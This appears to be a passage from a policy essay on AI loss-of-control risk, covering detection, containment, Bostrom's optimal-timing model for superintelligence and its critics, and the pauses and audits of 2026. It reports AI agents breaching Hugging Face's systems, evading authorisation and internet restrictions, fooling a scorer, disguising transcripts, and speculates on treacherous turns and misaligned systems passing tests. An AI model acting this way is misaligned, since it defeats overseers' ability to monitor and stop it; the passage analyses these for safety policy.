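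This argument is strong for failures that need wide adoption, but weaker inside AI companies, which already let AI write most of their code. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, so they think the speed of development matters less. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the harm was limited, and that giving agents access to shared computer systems is already a kind of deployment.

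The need for physical work would also give humans time. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it has to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. A misaligned AI that wanted new weapons or its own factories would have to order equipment, hire people and test prototypes, and someone could become suspicious at each step.

Governments can add delays deliberately. In Luuk's simulation of a purely digital field, a superintelligence finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary researcher. When 10 of the 100 steps required slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Waiting took up most of its schedule because it wasted so little time elsewhere. The result holds only if the AI cannot get round the authorisation, and the agents of 2026 repeatedly tried to get round theirs.

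Physical delays also matter less if the dangerous equipment already exists. Luuk calls this the "disaster waiting to happen" and models it as a separate route, in which the AI only has to get through a narrow barrier to something that can already cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI wouldn't have to build anything to switch off a power grid that operators control over a network.

### Why there might be less

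Outsiders may learn about a new system late, because companies use their most advanced systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could be automated without anyone outside knowing. If a company uses a model for three months before outsiders see it, and AI progress is ten times faster than today, outsiders would be behind by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

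A failure can also build up slowly and then finish quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that people will lose control gradually, so early detection would leave time to step in. The Hugging Face attack partly fits this, since the agents' unauthorised habits developed over about two months. But the agents gained administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command there, which is much too fast for a company that had planned its response around the earlier two months.

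People will take longer to notice a fault if the AI hides it. Suppose a daily check has a 50% chance of catching a fault. On average, people will find the fault on the second day. If the AI hides its behaviour well enough to cut that chance to 2%, the same check will take 50 days on average.

In small trials of the July agents, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places because an agent had disguised what it was doing. OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but investigators should be able to agree on whether the evidence is genuine.

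The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive people. They also described their attempts openly in their written reasoning, which made the attempts much easier to catch. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would try to deceive its overseers and might not write its plans down. It also wouldn't need to escape, because the company would keep supplying it with chips and asking it to help build its successors as long as its plans stayed hidden.

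### Stopping a system that has spread

Throughout the attack on Hugging Face, the models ran in tests that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping the tests. It could not have stopped copies running on other people's computers this way. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control but very little about what to do after one. In his framework, people contain the system so that it can't spread further, neutralise it, and make infrastructure and institutions resilient enough to limit the damage.

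A system can be contained without being eliminated. The Conficker worm, a self-copying program, infected millions of computers from late 2008. A coalition of companies and researchers made it nearly harmless by taking over the internet addresses it relied on for instructions, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it years later. Unlike Conficker, a rogue AI could think of a new plan if it were cut off in this way.

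Unlike a worm, however, an advanced AI doesn't fit on an ordinary computer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than a home computer has. Responders could therefore concentrate on data centres, whose owners know roughly who is renting their chips. This advantage would shrink if the AI could make a much smaller version of itself or pay for computing through stolen accounts.

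RAND, an American policy research organisation, has analysed three last-resort ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world, according to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*. These are using another AI to destroy it, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon to create an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, says people are unprepared for such a situation.

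Each option has serious drawbacks. An AI hunter would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue system and trustworthy enough to release onto the same networks, and people might struggle to recall it afterward. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so no single switch turns it off. Egypt's government cut off nearly the whole country in January 2011, but it had to order only a handful of providers to disconnect. A global shutdown would require rival states to cooperate, and it would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people responding to the failure.

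The electromagnetic pulse might be the worst of the three options. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to stop an AI would wreck the power supply that people depend on, while a well-shielded data centre might survive. These options mainly show how much less damage it would do to stop a system before it spreads.

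More ordinary plans concentrate on that earlier period. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to threats, including loss of control. It borrows methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what form the threat will take or when it will come. RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden crisis. Such exercises can help officials decide faster, provided that the people who would make the real decisions take part.

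Emergency plans should also take effect when people lose control of an AI, without waiting for a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a loss of control event as an AI evading its creators' control and acquiring resources on its own. It defines an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An AI that had copied itself into a dozen data centres and harmed nobody would not count as a catastrophe, but people might already have little time left to stop it.

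### Would institutions use the time?

More time to notice a failure and stop it helps only if people use it. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov argues that most stories of AI takeover assume fairly competent humans and therefore need a brilliant AI to beat them. He thinks a moderately superhuman AI might be enough. Such an AI could do original science but couldn't improve itself rapidly, and a careful civilisation would catch it.

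In his example, such AIs develop a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers. The work is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The intervention time could be years, but nobody stops the work because the people who are worried have no power, and the people with power are busy, have been persuaded that the danger is exaggerated, or are taking part.

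Kendiukhov lists other failures of this type, none of which requires the AI to deceive anyone. A government might order a company to switch off its safety filters because they hurt competitiveness, or a company might reject an alignment method because it raises costs by 2%. People might openly help a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

One commenter on the essay argued that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, so a badly run world might wreck those first and halt AI development while many people were still alive. This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, since the survivors might have lost a large part of civilisation. It also assumes that the damage would disable the chip factories before it killed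 everyone.

Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. The events of 2026 give this some support, but they also suggest that people may ignore a failure that doesn't embarrass them in public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the model, let outside investigators in, published a detailed timeline and set targets measured in minutes. Before the attack, it had a smaller near miss. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.

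A third objection was that existing scenarios already assume plenty of incompetence. A commenter noted that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the US government in *AI 2027* as competent. Even so, Kendiukhov could still be right that forecasters rarely explore the most careless outcomes. The weakest part of his argument is that he doesn't estimate how likely those outcomes are. Institutions vary a great deal. Knight Capital ignored 97 warning emails, but commercial flying has become extraordinarily safe, largely because the industry investigates every crash and acts on the findings.

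One commenter thought that expectations about competence explain much of the disagreement over alignment. Pessimists often agree that the optimists' methods could work but doubt that anyone will use them properly. Another commenter complained that nearly everyone who takes incompetence seriously wants to pause AI, so hardly anyone looks for other remedies. One such remedy would be surprise drills, in which an inspector could have a harmless agent break a rule inside an AI company and time how long the staff took to notice the violation, trace it and shut down every copy of the agent.

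## Deciding whether to pause, when, and for how long

If people need weeks to trace a failure, slower AI progress gives them a better chance of stopping the next one in time. But a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases, and anyone who died during the delay would miss that benefit. A pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh such losses, which depends partly on whether rivals also pause.

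### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will if it isn't treated. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people living in it.

He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

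(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people now alive count, so human extinction is no worse in this model than the early deaths of about eight billion people. He also assumes that everyone shares the benefits of success, that failure is no worse than death, and that somebody can choose the launch date. He adds that the calculation doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

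### The best time to launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). The average person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

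p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and halves every year, while 2.5% of people die each year. In the second year, waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, twice the share of people who die that year. In the third year it cuts the risk by only 2.5 points, about the same as the share who die. So waiting is worthwhile for about two and a half years (2.6 by the exact formula), until the risk falls to about 3.4%.

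| Wait | Risk at launch | People who die before launch | Average years of life expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 10% | 2.5% | 1,230 |
| 2 years | 5% | 4.9% | 1,267 |
| 2.6 years | 3.4% | 6.2% | 1,271 |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 11.8% | 1,232 |
| 10 years | 0.02% | 22.1% | 1,099 |

The last column changes little near its peak. Waiting five years instead of 2.6 lowers life expectancy by only about 3% but cuts the risk of extinction by more than a factor of five. Someone who cared even slightly about future generations would probably choose the longer wait.

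Slower safety progress shortens the best wait. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months, with a risk of nearly 19% at launch. If it falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because most people now alive would die before waiting had reduced the risk much. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon finished. It is longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

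Several changes to the assumptions make little difference to the worked example. Bostrom adds a 3% yearly discount on future benefits, then a doubling in the quality of life, then diminishing value for each extra year of life. The best wait stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years. Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which critics in the online discussion called arbitrary, to a million years changes the wait by only a few weeks.

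The best launch date varies much more from person to person. Under the same assumptions about risk, the best wait is about eight months for someone with ten years left to live and a little over three years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait.

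### Pausing with the finished system

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. In phase 1 the system doesn't exist yet, so researchers study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Phase 2 begins when somebody could launch the system and ends when they do. During this phase researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months and fast progress for about a year. After that he expects several years of progress at roughly the phase 1 rate, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

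Suppose the risk is 20% when phase 2 begins. It falls to 12% in three months and to 6% over the following year. After that, it falls by only a tenth of its remaining level each year. The best time to launch is after 15 months, when fast progress ends. The risk is still 6% then, but waiting another year would reduce it by only 0.6 percentage points, and 2.5% of people would die during that year.

Bostrom sums up his policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause in phase 2 lasts between a few months and a few years. He also finds cases where it is better to hurry through phase 1, because safety work is more productive once the system exists.

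Much depends on the size of the burst, which nobody has measured. The 2026 experiments with automated safety researchers provide some evidence that a burst would happen, but mainly for faults that people already know how to measure.

The model also assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. Bostrom considers that ordinary death rates might rise during phase 2, but not that the system might escape while researchers are studying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. If keeping the finished system in a laboratory carried a 5% yearly risk of killing everyone, the best wait in the example where launch risk starts at 20% and halves each year would drop from 2.6 years to about one year, and the risk at launch would be almost 10%.

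That result is mainly a reason not to hurry through phase 1. If the danger begins when the system exists, building it sooner brings the danger forward. A pause just before that point would give up some of the burst, but a mistake would be much easier to survive. Bostrom's policy is best suited to a system that researchers can examine piece by piece, or at reduced capability, before running it at full strength.

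### Launching or waiting according to tests

A fixed date makes little sense if researchers learn about the system during the pause. In Bostrom's more elaborate model, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. If the true risk is then 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing the test.

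Before the first test, safety work has lowered the average estimate from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. Under this policy, people launch early when the system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. In most cases the expected delay is short.

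Letting test results determine how long a pause lasts is better than naming a date in advance, but only if the tests are informative. In the model, a system that is 99% likely to cause a catastrophe nearly always fails its tests. But a misaligned system that waited to misbehave would pass every test, which would shorten the pause. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

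### What changes if future generations count

In earlier work, Bostrom argued that very long delays can be justified if they make humanity more likely to survive, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. His formula can show how much this changes the answer. Suppose that only the survival of civilisation matters, and that something other than AI has a 0.1% chance of ending it each year until a successful launch removes the danger. That 0.1% then replaces the death rate as the cost of waiting, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

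p* = 0.001/(0.001 + r)

The table compares the two views for an initial risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if only living people count | Best wait if only civilisation's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years (launch at 3.4% risk) | 7 years (launch at 0.1% risk) |
| 10% | 8 months (19%) | 29 years (0.9%) |
| 1% | None (20%) | 79 years (9%) |

Slow safety progress therefore makes waiting pointless for people who will die before it pays off, but makes a longer wait worthwhile for a civilisation that could last millions of years. The long waits in the last column assume that safety research continues at the same pace for decades and that the delay itself does no damage.

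People can give weight to more than one view. In the online discussion, a commenter modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk halves each year, they could then wait about eight years instead of 2.6, which would lower the risk at launch from 3.4% to about 0.06%.

Some writers reject the argument from future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that the argument was designed for dangers that would permanently end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a giant asteroid. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* also treats the asteroid as a very different case. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and might create a civilisation of its own. This possibility weakens the case for delay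 only for people who think such a civilisation could be about as valuable as a human one. The objection also depends on the AI creating beings with lives worth living, which a misaligned system might have no reason to do.

### Häggström and other critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out future people and reducing the interests of living people to their own well-being, when most people also want their families and the human world to continue. He expects that hardly anyone, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Häggström nonetheless counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI.

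Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The most important difference from surgery is that a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A defender of Bostrom could fairly reply that people who are dying haven't consented to a delay either, but that supports asking everyone rather than letting a company decide.

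Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that people should hurry, and the modest one that a particular moral view implies they should. Bostrom does clearly restrict his argument to that view in the abstract and the conclusion, and the paper's subtitle mentions "existing people". But the surgery analogy is easy to quote without that restriction.

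Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion. He said that he wouldn't endorse the view as his final position, but that it might be one part of a more complex view and that it is useful to study each part separately. He also argued that governments mostly act to benefit their present citizens and often leave debts to later generations. His critics pointed out that governments plan many decades ahead in their rules on nuclear waste and climate change. Neither side showed how much weight people give to the future, but because the peak in the worked example is flat, a small weight is enough to justify a longer pause.

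Another commenter compared a 97% chance of killing everyone with the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live very long lives. The simple inequality treats the two bargains as equal, but almost everyone would find the second monstrous. Bostrom replied that the inequality only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the second bargain produces far more unequal outcomes. The comparison is still a good reason not to rely on average life expectancy alone.

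The same commenter worried that people using the model would delay forever, because those who calculate today that they should wait three years would get the same answer next year. But the recommended wait gets shorter if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. In the worked example, it shrinks by exactly one year for each year that passes. Bostrom does worry that the people in charge could always have a personal reason to put the launch off a little longer.

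Other critics objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, and some people hope that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, could preserve those who die during a pause. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. If medicine halved the death rate, the best wait in the example would rise from 2.6 to 3.6 years.

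Some commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If failure were as bad as success is good, the simple inequality would become

(1 − x) · 1400 − x · 1400 > 40

and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. This matters most for human seizures of power, which might leave the victims alive.

### A short pause at the threshold

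Of the practical options, Bostrom most favours a short pause by the leading developer. When that company is ready to launch, it uses some of its lead over its competitors for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends automatically when a rival catches up.

The main problem is that the frontrunner's lead may be very short. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. If the risk halves each year, a three-month pause lowers it only from 20% to about 17%. With the burst of progress in the two-phase example, the same pause lowers it to 12%. A pause by the frontrunner is useful mainly if that burst happens or the pause persuades others to stop too.

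If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. If the pause came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would have helped more.

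### Limits on the rate of improvement

Limiting how fast AI capabilities can increase would let progress continue while giving people time to check each step. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider such a limit. Governments could also make further development conditional on adequate monitoring of automated research, or on consultation with a wider range of people. Senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so at least some people inside the leading companies take the idea seriously. Amodei has separately called for legal limits on AI that builds its own successors.

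If a rule allowed capability to double at most once every six months, a thousandfold gain would take at least five years. The same gain took just over 13 months in the earlier example, where each generation took 20% less time than the one before.

But regulators would need a measure of capability, and there is no agreed unit. A company could report a low score by testing its model badly, or the model could deliberately underperform. A minimum time between generations would be easier to enforce, because investigators could check it against a company's records. A company might respond by making each generation a much larger improvement on the last, so the rule would probably also need to limit the size of training runs.

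Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for checking compliance before they need them. They also recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, ways to pause particular research workloads, and isolated networks for some tests. They warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though an appeal could take longer than the emergency.

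### Reporting and embedded auditors

Chan and colleagues' first policy priority is visibility into how fast companies are moving, because nobody can enforce a speed limit on AI development without it. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI workers. These figures would also help economists estimate the returns to research effort.

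Companies would also have to report incidents involving their internal systems and explain how they oversee those systems. Independent evaluators could test a model before the company starts using it internally. Governments could go further and place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at power plants. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules should apply mainly to companies at the frontier of automated research.

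Auditing is the easiest option to start and does the least by itself. An auditor who discovers that AI research has sped up tenfold can't slow it down without a rule that sets out what happens next. Auditors can also become too friendly with the company they inspect, especially if it pays them. They would need access to raw records, a way to alert the government directly, and a threshold agreed in advance at which work stops.

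Other preparations would be useful even if no pause happened. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans, fund medical countermeasures and make sure citizens have AI tools to help them contest unlawful uses of AI. They also recommend that countries share information about incidents and run war games, because a sudden advance by one country might tempt its rivals to strike first.

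### A long international prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering in the meantime to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help with the transition. A ban of this length follows from their belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

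The ban would need the cooperation of every country able to build large data centres, and inspectors who could find hidden ones. Controlling algorithms would be harder than controlling chips. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If that continued during a three-year ban on large training runs, developers would need only about 1/256 as much computing power for the same result when the ban ended. But the ban would also slow research on algorithms, since researchers could run fewer large experiments. If enough of that research continued, ending the ban could still set off the sudden jump it was meant to prevent.

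Bostrom lists several other ways in which a prohibition could fail. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Countries might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up fighting. A system strict enough to prevent both could develop into a global police state. The ban might also last forever, and humanity would never get the benefits of superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so his list is more useful as a guide to what a treaty would have to guard against than as evidence that a treaty would fail.

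### Rivals who do not stop

Every option is weaker if some developers ignore it, but a pause can be worthwhile even if a rival might overtake. Suppose a leading company could cut its own risk from 20% to 10% by waiting a year. During that year there is a probability q that a less careful rival launches first, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The pause lowers the overall risk if

0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) < 0.2

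which is true when q is below 50%. If the rival's risk is 60%, q has to be below 20%. A company that says it can't pause because of its rivals is therefore making a claim about how close they are and how careless they would be. Outsiders can ask for evidence of both.

The company also has a reason to exaggerate, because it profits from continuing. Its pause may itself change q, since rivals who see the leader stop might stop too, or might speed up because they now have a chance to win. An agreement to pause together, with inspectors, is valuable mainly because it makes rivals' responses easier to predict.

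### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies showed in 2026 that they can pause, at least briefly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

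OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This condition is closer than a fixed period to Bostrom's policy of waiting for good test results, but OpenAI chose it and would decide whether it had been met.

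These pauses all followed failures, and the companies could choose what to exempt. Promises made in advance have been less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was honest about the competitive pressure, but the change removes the commitment in a close race, when every developer is most tempted to cut corners.

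Amodei has since called for "an extra year or two". Anthropic's own delay to its next frontier model, announced in November, was for at least six weeks. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each year, the length of the pause makes a large difference:

| Length of pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19.5% |
| 6 weeks | 18.5% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 2 years | 5% |

Six weeks could lower the risk further during a burst of safety progress, to about 16% at the rate in the two-phase example. But the companies' fixed pauses are all far shorter than the period Amodei says is needed, and Anthropic can't provide that much time unless its rivals also slow down.

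The US government has so far relied on the companies' cooperation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord resembles the auditing that Chan and colleagues recommend, but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, which makes a mandatory speed limit unlikely in the near future.

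Since then, the companies' public positions have changed more than their obligations. OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes, and Meta's chief AI officer has rejected handing society over to AI. Either position could become a rule if governments defined the limit and gave inspectors the power to stop a training run. Until then, any company can keep going, and its rivals have to assume it will.
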